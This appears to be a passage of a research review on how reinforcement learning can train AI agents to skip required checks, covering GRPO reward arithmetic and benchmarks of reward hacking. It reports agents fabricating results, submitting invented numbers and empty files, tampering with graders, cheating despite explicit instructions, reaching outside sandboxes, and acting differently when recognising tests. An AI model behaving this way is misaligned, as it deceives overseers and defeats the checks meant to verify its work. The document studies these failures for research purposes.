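In 51 of the 60 disagreements, the software accepted a question that the human reviewer considered invalid. It missed about 14% of the invalid questions, and about 97% of the questions it flagged were invalid. (The paper gives these figures as 86.1% precision and 97.2% recall, which reverses the usual meaning of the two terms.) The true rate of violations was therefore probably somewhat higher than the published one.

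### What to report

A developer who has stored the traces can produce most of the following with a short program:

- **The four counts.** How many runs had a good result with the protocol followed, a good result with it broken, a bad result with it followed, and a bad result with it broken. If the outcome is a number, such as the reduction in program size, give its average for compliant and non-compliant runs separately.
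- **Bypasses of each required check.** How often the check was due and how often the agent went on without it, with malformed calls counted separately.
- **Refusals and unfinished runs.** How many there were, and how the averages treat them.
- **The rules.** Their exact wording, which ones are mandatory, and any weights.
- **The checker's accuracy.** How often it missed a violation and how often it flagged a compliant run, judged against human ratings of a sample that includes both.
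- **The set-up.** The model, the surrounding software and the generation settings, which should be the same for the outcome and compliance figures.
- **The amount of evidence.** The number of tasks, attempts per task and separate training runs, with a margin of error for the main comparisons.

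## How training can reward skipping a check

Counts like these show how often an agent skips a required check, but not why. Training may have rewarded the agent for skipping it. This can happen even if the reward contains no mistake and the model does not understand the rule it breaks, as long as runs without the check score slightly better on average than runs with it.

### Compliance as a habit

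*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "equivalence class" for different behaviours that earn the same reward. Its example is a flawed evaluator that gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. In the online shop, runs with and without the identity check form such a class.

Suppose SFT has taught an agent to make the identity check in 90% of its runs. An outcome reward does nothing to maintain that rate, so the habit lasts only until training changes it. Many versions of GRPO penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, which protects old habits in general, but a strong penalty would also stop the model from improving.

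If the check made no difference to the score, chance differences between runs would strengthen the habit in some groups and weaken it in others, and most of these effects would cancel out. A small but consistent gain from skipping the check would add up instead. Even an outcome-neutral rule can produce such a gain, because carrying out the step can make the task harder to complete. The customer may not have the details to hand, or the agent may run out of permitted turns. Li and Shi observe that shortcuts tend to speed up a resolution, at least in the short term.

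Each extra tool call is also another chance to fail. If 5% of calls are malformed and a malformed call ends the run, an agent that needs one call succeeds 95% of the time. An agent that first checks identity needs two calls and succeeds only about 90% of the time. Training would then favour skipping the check, even though the check itself doesn't interfere with the task.

### Four runs of the same task

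GRPO can turn a small gain from skipping a check into a strong training signal. Suppose an agent attempts a task four times and receives a score between 0 and 1 for each attempt, such as the share of a program's instructions it removed. The two attempts that make the required check score 0.40 and 0.42, and the two that skip it score 0.45 and 0.46.

The mean is 0.4325 and the standard deviation is about 0.0238. The advantage of the lowest-scoring run is therefore

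$$\frac{0.40 - 0.4325}{0.0238} \approx -1.36.$$

The table gives the advantages for all four runs, first under the outcome reward alone and then with a bonus for making the check.

| Run | Outcome score | Advantage, no bonus | Advantage, bonus of 0.05 | Advantage, bonus of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check made | 0.40 | −1.36 | −0.90 | +0.61 |
| Check made | 0.42 | −0.52 | +1.51 | +1.31 |
| Check bypassed | 0.45 | +0.73 | −0.90 | −1.14 |
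| Check bypassed | 0.46 | +1.15 | +0.30 | −0.79 |

Without a bonus, training reinforces both bypassing runs and discourages both compliant ones. The bypassing runs scored only 0.045 higher on average, but dividing by the standard deviation, 0.0238, multiplies every difference by about 42. Scores of 0.400, 0.402, 0.405 and 0.406 would have given the same advantages, even though their differences are a tenth of the size.

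In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out the same loss of information in groups of two runs. Rewards of 0 and 1 give the same pair of advantages as rewards of 0 and 2, so a run that satisfies two goals gets no more credit than a run that satisfies one.

Runs that skip the check may score higher in one group for unrelated reasons, and GRPO cannot separate cause from coincidence within a group. But a single group changes the model only slightly, so training may weaken the habit of checking only if such runs score higher in group after group.

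An obvious remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages in the example would then range from −0.0325 to +0.0275, so a small gain would produce only a small push. The push would still be in the wrong direction, though, and the change can cause trouble elsewhere. Liu and colleagues tried it when training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call tools. Their reward combined a correctness score, from −3 to 3, with one point for the required output format. These are averages over five training runs:

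| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |

The model trained without the division became much better at the task but lost what little format compliance it had, even though the reward included a point for format. Liu and colleagues suggest that removing the division made training unstable. Another possible reason is that the correctness score had six times the range of the format reward, so without the division, groups that differed in correctness would have dominated the updates.

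### Adding a bonus for compliance

A bonus of 0.05 raises the average reward of the compliant runs to 0.46, just above the 0.455 of the bypassing runs. But as the table above shows, one compliant run still has a negative advantage and one bypassing run still has a positive one. With a bonus of 0.10, training reinforces both compliant runs and discourages both bypasses. In this group, the bonus has to exceed 0.045 to favour compliance on average, and 0.065 to give both compliant runs a positive advantage and both bypassing runs a negative one.

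A formula from Li and Shi helps to explain why a bonus that is only just large enough works badly. If $O$ is the outcome score, $\Phi$ is 1 for a compliant run and 0 for a bypass, and $\beta$ is the bonus, the variance of the total reward within the group is

$$\mathrm{Var}(O + \beta\Phi) = \mathrm{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi).$$

When bypassing runs score higher, the last term is negative, so a small bonus partly cancels the outcome signal. In the example, a bonus of 0.05 cuts the standard deviation from 0.0238 to 0.0083. GRPO then divides by this smaller number, which magnifies the remaining differences, mostly those between runs of the same kind.

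The division can also help compliance. Suppose all four runs have the same outcome score and two of them make the check. A bonus of 0.001 then gives the compliant runs an advantage of +1 and the bypassing runs −1, and a bonus of 10 would give the same advantages. A tiny bonus is therefore enough for a rule that has no effect on the outcome score, and the size of the bonus matters only when skipping the check brings some gain.

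Liu and colleagues propose calculating the advantage for each reward separately and then adding the results. Li and Shi also separate the outcome from the rules in this way. In the example, the compliance part would be +1 for each compliant run and −1 for each bypass, whatever the size of the bonus. Adding the outcome part gives −0.36 and +0.48 for the compliant runs and −0.27 and +0.15 for the bypasses, before a final rescaling across the batch. This only barely favours compliance. If the compliance part counted one and a half times as much as the outcome part, both compliant runs would have positive totals and both bypasses would have negative ones. The developer therefore has to choose a weight instead of a bonus size.

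### When every run skips the check

These bonuses have no effect if all four runs bypass the check. No run earns the bonus, so the advantages depend only on the outcome scores, and training reinforces whichever bypassing run scored highest. A penalty would also have no effect, because it would lower all four rewards and their mean by the same amount.

If the agent makes the check with probability $p$, a group of $G$ independent runs contains both kinds of run with probability

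$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

With four runs per group, the chance that a group contains both compliant and bypassing runs is 87.5% when the agent complies half the time, 18.5% when it complies 5% of the time, and 3.9% when it complies 1% of the time. A compliant run grouped with three bypasses that have the same outcome score would be strongly reinforced, with an advantage of +1.73. But mixed groups become rarer as compliance falls, and there are none if the agent never complies, so a bonus can preserve a habit much more easily than it can restore one.

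Li and Shi argue that a penalty for bad moves almost always provides a signal early in training, because the agent will make the bad move in some runs in a group and not in others. This is reasonable for an action the agent takes only occasionally, such as deleting files, but less convincing for a required check that it never makes. Their method accounts for this by adding a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour for training to reinforce.

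### When a bypass earns more

Many rewards simply add a weighted bonus for following the protocol to a weighted outcome score. If the bonus is $b$, its weight is $w_f$, the weight of the outcome is $w_a$, and skipping the check improves the outcome score by $\Delta$, a bypass earns more than compliance when

$$w_a\,\Delta > w_f\,b.$$

This assumes that the scoring software detects whether the agent ran the check. If it tests only for valid brackets and a final answer, a run that skips the check keeps the bonus, so any gain from skipping is enough for training to reward it. *AwareCompiler* may be an example. Lin and colleagues describe a format reward that covers the agent's reasoning, its query to the knowledge base and its answer, but they do not mention the required test with `instrcount`. A separate reward covers "tool protocols", which may include that test.

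A breach can also make the result worse, for example when a badly formatted answer cannot be used. Then $\Delta$ is negative, and the breach does not increase the total reward for any positive weights.

For Compiler-R1, the condition is

$$w_a\,\alpha\,\Delta > 1.5\,w_f,$$

where $\Delta$ is the extra share of the original program that the bypassing agent removes. With equal weights and $\alpha = 1$, the agent would have to remove an extra 150% of the program. The most it could gain is 1, if the compliant run removed nothing and the bypassing run removed everything, so the condition could never hold.

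With other weights, the bypass could earn more reward. For example, a program might have 1,000 instructions originally and 700 after `-Oz`. A compliant agent tests a proposal that beats `-Oz` by 0.1% and must submit it, while an agent that goes straight to the search finds a sequence that beats `-Oz` by 3%. The second agent removes about 20 more instructions, so $\Delta$ is about 0.02. The bypass would earn more if $w_a\alpha$ were more than about 74 times $w_f$. A developer who expressed the reduction in percentage points instead of as a fraction would have set $\alpha$ to 100, and with equal weights the bypass would then earn more.

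Pan and colleagues do not report $\alpha$ or the two weights, so the idea that their reward encouraged bypasses is unproved. Compliance rose during reinforcement learning at all three model sizes, which is evidence against it. For most programs, the format bonus probably outweighed anything the agent could gain by breaking the protocol, but bypassing could still have earned a higher reward on a minority of them. If it did, bypasses should be most common where the search tool beats the agent's own proposals by the widest margin.

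Knowing the reward weights would not be enough to determine what the model learned. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with one reward for correct answers and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight on the length reward should have made longer answers more common, but under GRPO it changed their share on AIME problems by less than half a percentage point. Only cutting the weight to a quarter had a clear effect.

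Liu and colleagues attribute this to length being a much easier goal. Dividing by the standard deviation may also have contributed. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, only length distinguishes them, and the division completely cancels the weight given to length. The inequality therefore shows which of two runs earns more, but not how much training will change the model.

A developer can avoid this balancing by making one reward conditional on another. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, accuracy on AIME under their own method rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. A developer could similarly give the outcome reward only to runs that made a required check. A run that skipped the check would then get no reward, however good its result. But an agent that never made the check would get no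 reward on any run and would have no compliant run to learn from.

### If the model never learned the check

Low compliance after training does not mean that training reduced it. Compiler-R1's 3B model, for example, rarely followed the protocol even before reinforcement learning began.

A poor starting point and an incentive to bypass the check can occur together, and they are easy to confuse. Someone who saw only the final model might conclude that the bonus was too small when the problem was the starting point.

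### If formatting broke down

An agent can also remain able to choose the right action but lose the ability to write it in the required form. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) observed this in two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. They trained the models on 300 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use. A run earned a reward of 1 if the final state and the tool calls both passed a comparison with a reference solution, and 0 otherwise.

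GRPO without SFT made both models worse. Qwen2.5 fell from an average score of 3.5% to zero, and Qwen3 from 12.5% to 1.5%. To find out why, Hao and colleagues sorted the models' outputs into four types:

- **Healthy tool calls** are complete requests that the software can run.
- **Healthy responses** are ordinary text with no stray pieces of a tool call.
- **Polluted outputs** mix the two, for example by leaving out the marker that closes a call or putting an end-of-turn marker inside it.
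- **Collapsed outputs** contain an end-of-turn marker, sometimes after a marker that opens a tool call, and almost nothing else.

Qwen2.5 at first produced mostly healthy outputs, but polluted outputs then became more common, and collapsed ones eventually took over. Hao and colleagues conclude that training had raised the probability of these special markers far too much. They also suggest in an appendix that the model was ending the interaction early to maximise its reward or avoid penalties. That doesn't fit the reward they describe, which contained no penalties and would rarely have given a point to an almost empty run.

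They then tested the models on ACEBench, a second benchmark with unfamiliar tools. With the call format used in training, the collapsed Qwen2.5 model scored zero, compared with 31.6% for the original model. With a different format, it scored 24.75%, close to the original model's 26.0%. The collapsed model had evidently kept much of its ability to use tools but failed to apply it in the training format. This is weaker evidence about longer procedures, because even the original model scored zero on the multi-turn tasks in the new format.

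Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning prevented the collapse in Qwen2.5, which then scored 17.25%, but Qwen3 still fell to zero. Hao and colleagues blame a mismatch in Qwen3's training, where the reinforcement learning prompts included an empty reasoning section that the SFT examples lacked. Alternating SFT with reinforcement learning worked for both models, with best scores of 25.75% and 23.25%.

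The final Compiler-R1 models cannot have had a problem as severe, because their compliance was higher than after SFT. Milder formatting trouble is quite possible, especially in the 7B model, whose compliance depended heavily on the repetition penalty. But that model was already sensitive to the penalty after SFT, so reinforcement learning may not have been the cause. Formatting trouble is a less likely explanation for the 3B model, which Pan and colleagues say bypassed the test, because its compliance hardly changed with the penalty.

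### What the traces would show

The three explanations predict different traces, provided that the researchers saved some from several points in training:

| | Skipping earned a higher reward | The model never learned the check | Formatting broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early in training** | Many runs make the check | Few runs make the check | Many runs make the check, in valid calls |
| **Later in training** | Calls stay valid, but the check disappears | The check stays rare or spreads slowly | Stray or missing markers appear, then nearly empty turns |
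| **Total reward on the same task** | Higher for runs without the check | No higher for runs without the check | Lower for runs with broken calls |
| **Most promising remedy** | A larger bonus for the check | More SFT examples that include it | SFT between rounds of reinforcement learning, or a different call format |

Traces from the end of training are much less informative, because a valid search call with no check before it could come from a model that had dropped the check or from one that had never learned it. Formatting errors can also look like skipped checks. If the agent tries to call `instrcount` but leaves out a bracket, then calls the search tool correctly, a program that counts only valid calls will record a search with no check before it. Attempted checks therefore need a separate count.

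The most direct test of the incentive explanation uses rewards that GRPO has already calculated. For every group that contains both compliant and bypassing runs, a researcher can subtract the average total reward of the bypassing runs from that of the compliant ones. If the difference is usually negative, training was rewarding the bypass, whatever weights the developers chose. If it is usually positive, the reward was working as intended, and something else caused the low compliance.

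## Whether reinforcement learning or task difficulty is the cause

Saved traces and rewards can show whether a training run favoured bypasses, but most developers do not publish them, so researchers have compared finished models instead. They give agents tasks that contain shortcuts and count how often each agent takes one. Models trained heavily by reinforcement learning usually take more shortcuts, and most models take more on harder tasks. The two effects are hard to separate, because models that differ in reinforcement learning usually differ in other ways too, and harder tasks may also offer more shortcuts.

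Most of this work measures reward hacking, which is broader than skipping a required check. For example, an agent that copies a leaked answer is reward hacking even if its instructions never required a check.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Its main tasks fall into four families: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through service logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing a dataset from scattered files. Each family has six steps. In the log family, the agent finds when the fault occurred, extracts the matching request identifiers, joins them to stored records, works out the cause, writes a script to fix the problem and tests the script on replayed logs.

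The agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, where it can run commands and read and write files. It has 15 minutes per task, and its instructions contain nothing about monitoring or cheating. A grader outside the sandbox then recomputes the right answer, and a separate program searches the agent's log for exploits. A run can therefore be correct and still count as an exploit. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

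The program sorts exploits into six categories:

- Leakage: the agent takes the answer from a file that is not part of the task.
- Tampering: the agent changes the code or settings that measure its work.
- Sequence manipulation: the agent skips a required step, such as a verification, or fabricates the step's output.
- Proxy gaming: the agent satisfies a weak check, for example with a file that has the right format but lacks the required content.
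- Special-casing: the agent fits its solution to the tests it can see.
- Denial of evaluation: the agent disrupts the grading, for example by crashing the grader.

Sequence manipulation was the most common type of exploit, at 31% of the total. In one case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions and found that it checked only for three numbers and a model file. DeepSeek-R1-Zero then submitted invented numbers and an empty file, reasoning that it should prioritise a valid submission because time was short.

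That agent did much more than skip a check. The category combines such fabrications with plain omissions, and Thaman does not count the two separately, so skipped checks alone could be a much smaller share. (The ranking also depends on a rule for runs with several exploits. A run with both sequence manipulation and leakage, for example, counts under sequence manipulation.)

Each step also has a hard version, with more data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden tests. These are the results for all 13 models:

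| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
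| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

An agent did not need exploits to do well. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but o3 used an exploit in 11.8% of its standard runs and Opus in none.

### Two models from the same base

The best evidence in the benchmark about reinforcement learning comes from the two DeepSeek models. They share an architecture and initial training on text, but DeepSeek-V3's later training centred on supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. V3's exploit rate was 0.6% (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and R1-Zero's was 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The gap was between 11.7 and 15.1 percentage points in every task family.

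Comparing R1-Zero with V3 does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, as Thaman acknowledges, because everything after the models' initial training differs. R1-Zero had more reinforcement learning than V3, but it also lacked the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that may have taught V3 to do tasks as instructed. The difference in their results could mean that reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to take shortcuts, that SFT taught V3 not to, or both. A better experiment would train V3 further with reinforcement learning alone and test it again.

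The exact percentages also don't fit the reported sample size. Thaman reports ten instances per task family for each model. Even if all six steps of each instance count separately, one exploit in a family would give a rate of 1.7%, but V3's rates for the four families are between 0.4% and 0.8%. Thaman must have used more runs than reported or weighted them in a way the paper does not explain. A gap of 13 points would probably remain after a correction, but small differences between other models might not.

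The other companies' models show a similar pattern. OpenAI's four reasoning models, which were trained with extensive reinforcement learning, exploited tasks far more often than GPT-4o did. Thaman also contrasts Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the grounds that the older model's training leaned more towards reasoning. This comparison is less convincing, since Anthropic may have worked harder to prevent exploits in the later model. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always lead to frequent exploits, since both Claude 4.5 models were trained with it and neither used an exploit on the standard tasks.

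### Before and after reasoning training

A study with more pairs of models reached a similar result. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured how often models score well through actions that their developers or users did not intend. They built eight settings, of which these four give a good idea of the range:

- A customer service agent must send every customer a link for rating its performance. It games the task if it withholds the link from rude customers more often than from friendly ones.
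- A sales agent cannot reach its quota with valid sales. It games the task if it reaches the quota by recording invalid ones.
- A data-entry agent finds that one of its task files is empty. It games the task if it makes up an answer that passes a loose format check and doesn't report the problem.
- A coding agent must write a program that passes a set of tests, one of which is wrong. It games the task if its program passes them all.

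The customer service setting is the closest to a skipped protocol step, because the agent must send the link whatever the likely rating.

The researchers tested four pairs of openly available models in these settings. Each pair was one model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a rise of 50% could mean going from 10% of runs to 15%. Averaged over the models, the rate rose in all but one setting. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because developers do much of this training on code.

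Greater skill accounts for some of the increase. Before reinforcement learning, some models didn't get far enough in complicated tasks, such as data entry, to game them. The models in each pair also differed in other parts of their training. DeepSeek's R1 had extra supervised fine-tuning, and its rate was 56% higher than V3's. In the OLMo 3 pair, which had the smallest increase, the second model was also trained on preferences between answers. The first model had already learned to imitate reasoning traces from two other models trained by reinforcement learning, so it may have picked up some of their behaviour.

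More reasoning during the test had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more often at a high reasoning setting than at a low one, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with reasoning switched off as at any other setting, so longer reasoning alone is a poor explanation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the companies' training runs, so they could not tell whether the models had learned particular shortcuts in training or a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

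In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks in which cheating could earn a reward. They then tested it on tasks that it could pass only by cheating, because the tests contradicted the instructions. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%.

Two versions of the model had learned a set of written rules, including one against gaming evaluations, before reinforcement learning. Both still learned to cheat, and adding questions that rewarded them for following the rules did not reduce the cheating. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to cheat when its training tasks reward cheating, even if the model has already learned a rule against it. But the experiment used one fairly small model, and cheating was possible in every coding task it trained on, which is unlikely in ordinary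 training.

Ordinary training tasks can still contain such opportunities by accident. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reward hacking in a developer's early experiments, where agents given bug-fixing tasks often looked up the published fix and copied it, which passed the tests and earned the reward.

### Harder tasks

In the Reward Hacking Benchmark, all 13 models had higher exploit rates on the hard tasks than on the standard ones. The increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are too small to be convincing on their own, but if difficulty made no difference, all 13 rates would rise by chance only about one time in 8,000. A successful run without exploits typically took 23 tool calls on a hard task and 12 on a standard one, so a shortcut saved the agent more work on hard tasks.

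The two DeepSeek models allow a rough comparison between the effects of task difficulty and training. V3's exploit rate was 3.3 percentage points higher on the hard tasks than on the standard ones, and R1-Zero's was 8.4 points higher. R1-Zero's rate exceeded V3's by 13.3 points on the standard tasks and 18.4 on the hard ones. For this pair, the difference in training mattered more than the difference in difficulty, although a larger increase in difficulty could change that. Difficulty also had a larger effect on R1-Zero, the model with more reinforcement learning, so each factor may amplify the other.

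Thaman argues that the hard tasks offered the same opportunities for exploits and only took more work to complete honestly. This is doubtful, because the hard tasks also contained more decoys. Elsewhere the paper lists decoys and cached answers among the files that an agent could misuse. Some of the increase may therefore come from more opportunities for exploits.

The benchmark also includes chains of steps, where each step needs the output of the one before. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. In every task family, the fifth step is the first that the agent cannot check. In the data pipeline, for instance, the agent can count rows and check formats in the early steps, but the fifth step tests its model on data that the agent never sees. Thaman suggests that agents are more likely to fake a step when they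 cannot confirm that they have done it properly.

Longer chains give an agent more chances to use an exploit, but this alone would produce a steady rise. If the chance were 1.5% at every step, 5.9% of four-step chains and 7.3% of five-step chains would contain an exploit. The jump therefore needs another explanation, and the hidden tests are a reasonable candidate. However, the fifth step was always the first with hidden tests, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the tests from the effect of the step's position. Moving the hidden tests to the third step would help separate them. Each model also attempted only five chains of each length, so the jump rests on few runs. The average exploit rate at length five was 8.1%, or about five of 65 chains if the average covers all 13 models.

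Games make it easier to change difficulty without changing anything else. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on three puzzles: the word-guessing game Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle. Each puzzle had a bug that the agent could exploit and a hidden file containing the answer. The researchers made the puzzles harder in five stages by allowing fewer guesses, adding disks or shuffling the tiles more. For most models and puzzles, the rate of cheating rose at each stage. Because the shortcuts did not change, this is probably the best evidence that difficulty itself matters, although each model played only ten games per puzzle at each stage.

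Results from coding are more mixed. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models on twenty tasks and found that harder tasks tended to draw cheating attempts from more of them. It measured difficulty by how much scores varied between runs, an imperfect measure because scores would also vary little on a task no model could solve. But in the experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, easy coding problems had one of the highest average rates of gaming of all eight settings, higher than that of hard coding problems. A program counted as gaming only if it passed every test, which is more difficult on a hard problem. Agents may be more willing to cheat on hard tasks but less able to cheat successfully.

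In June 2025, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, an early report by the independent evaluator METR, raised task difficulty as a possible cause of reward hacking. OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. That implies a rate of at least 30% on RE-Bench, and on one of its tasks o3 cheated in every run. METR suggested that the rate might be higher on RE-Bench because the tasks were harder, because the agent could read the code that scored it, or because the surrounding software was different, but the data were not enough to determine which mattered most.

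Task difficulty may matter because repeated failures lead an agent to look for shortcuts. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey et al., 2026) used everyday stories to find a pattern of activity inside three models that grows stronger as failures accumulate. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, this activity rose in the turns before an agent cheated. Reducing it moderately made a Qwen model cheat less, which suggests that the activity helps to cause cheating. Reducing it further led the model to interpret failing tests as passing. In GPT-OSS, however, the activity distinguished cheating runs from honest successes but not from honest failures, so in that model it may show only that the task was going badly.

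### Instructions against cheating

If training and difficulty make shortcuts more attractive, a developer might hope to prevent them with a clear instruction. METR tried this with o3 on one RE-Bench task, running each version of the prompt 20 times. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reproduces the results:

| Addition to the prompt | Share of runs with reward hacking |
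|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

None of the additions clearly helped, and the agent planned to cheat in most runs with each of them. With 20 runs per prompt, differences of 10 or 15 percentage points could easily be chance. The agent was not confused about the task. After one plan to cheat, METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan matched the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time.

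In later tests, instructions modestly reduced cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, recorded reward hacking in 57.1% of judgements on agents' final solutions. A prompt asking for valid work lowered the rate by about six percentage points. In the puzzle experiments, telling models to follow the rules reduced cheating in all five models, and explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it further, but neither instruction eliminated it.

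Specific instructions seem to work better. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues named the exact behaviour to avoid, such as sharing the rating link selectively, gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Gaming fell close to zero in the sales setting, but the instructions helped less in coding. They point out that developers rarely know every exploit in advance. A required check is easier to protect this way because the developer already knows which step the agent must not skip.

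### When nobody states the rule

The wording of a prompt can also matter because it leaves a rule out. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a small Hong Kong asset manager with 415 contact records. An agent running on DeepSeek's chat model had to email quarterly updates to existing clients who counted as professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. Only 14 people qualified.

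One version of the prompt included these conditions, while the other included only a statement that the agent helped with client communications and quarterly reporting. In both versions, a simulated manager then sent up to six messages complaining that the agent had reached too few people, without giving it permission to relax any of the conditions.

The agent contacted ineligible people in four of 15 runs when the conditions were stated and in 13 of 15 when they were left out, including one run in which it emailed 220 people. If the wording made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 400 experiments. The model, data and pressure were the same, so neither reinforcement learning nor task difficulty can explain the gap. As in AM-Bench, breaking unstated rules is little evidence of disobedience, but the four breaches with the conditions stated are closer to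 a bypass.

Even when it knew the conditions, the agent searched for people outside them in all 15 runs, though it usually decided not to contact them. Voroshilov concludes that under pressure it gave up whichever condition was cheapest to drop, meaning the one whose removal added the most people, regardless of its legal importance. The results only partly support this:

| Version of the data | People eligible | If the investor condition is dropped | If the consent condition is dropped | What the agent dropped |
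|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few eligible contacts | 14 | 94 | 140 | Investor condition |
| Very few with consent | 8 | 19 | 140 | Consent condition |

In the first row, dropping the consent condition would have added more people, but the agent kept it. It may have treated consent as more important and dropped it only when the alternative added very few people. The choice changed with the data, so a test at one firm may not show which rule the agent would break at another.

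The study used one main model, with only two runs on a second, and did not compare models with different amounts of reinforcement learning. Voroshilov works commercially in AI governance and developed the controls that the paper recommends, but the comparison between the two prompts does not depend on those controls.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these comparisons date from 2024 and 2025, and some developers report large improvements since then. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models in sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses. Recent models still reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier ones. *Coding or Cheating?* also concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported in older ones.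 If Anthropic still relies on reinforcement learning, as it did for the Claude 4.5 models, then the method does not inevitably lead to a high rate of rule-breaking.

Some of the improvement may be limited to tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it had recognised a test and that this had influenced a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for other recent Claude models. Anthropic has published little about whether recognising a test makes the model behave better, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement carries over to ordinary use.

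## Whether larger or smaller models skip more checks

Increasing a model's size could improve or reduce its compliance. A larger model may be better at noticing that it can reach the result without a step, and it has more memorised knowledge to use in place of a required lookup. A smaller model is more likely to lose track of a long procedure and miss a step. Both effects could occur, because taking a shortcut and losing track are different kinds of failure.

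The effect of model size on skipped checks is hard to test because size (the number of parameters) usually changes together with capability and training. Compiler-R1 used the same training recipe at three sizes, but with only one training run per size, it could not separate the effect of size from chance.

### Seven models on the same procedures

Elkoussy and Perez gave seven models twelve kinds of procedure at five levels of difficulty. In one procedure, the agent fetches a list of numbers, sends the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and passes all the results to a third tool, which adds them up. The tools had names like `tool_a` and did made-up arithmetic, so no model could already know the answer. Each model made 360 runs. Compliance is the weighted share of rules that the model followed in a run.

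| Model | Listed size (billions) | Compliance | Correct answers | Whole sequence in order | Right number of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 26 | 0.617 | 32.5% | 11.1% | 87.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 0.789 | 50.8% | 29.2% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 80 | 0.874 | 43.3% | 68.6% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 158 | 0.596 | 55.6% | 11.9% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 | 0.909 | 98.9% | 62.2% | 98.3% |
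| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 671 | 0.735 | 94.4% | 15.3% | 95.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 1,000 | 0.831 | 82.8% | 45.0% | 93.2% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave more than twice as many correct answers as Qwen3-Next-80B but complied less. On one procedure, Gemma-4-26B scored 96.5% for compliance but got only 6.7% of the answers right. That procedure has no tool for adding up the results, so the model may have made the right calls and then got the sum wrong.

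A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. If $d_i$ is the difference between a model's rank by size and its rank by score, and $n$ is the number of models, the correlation is

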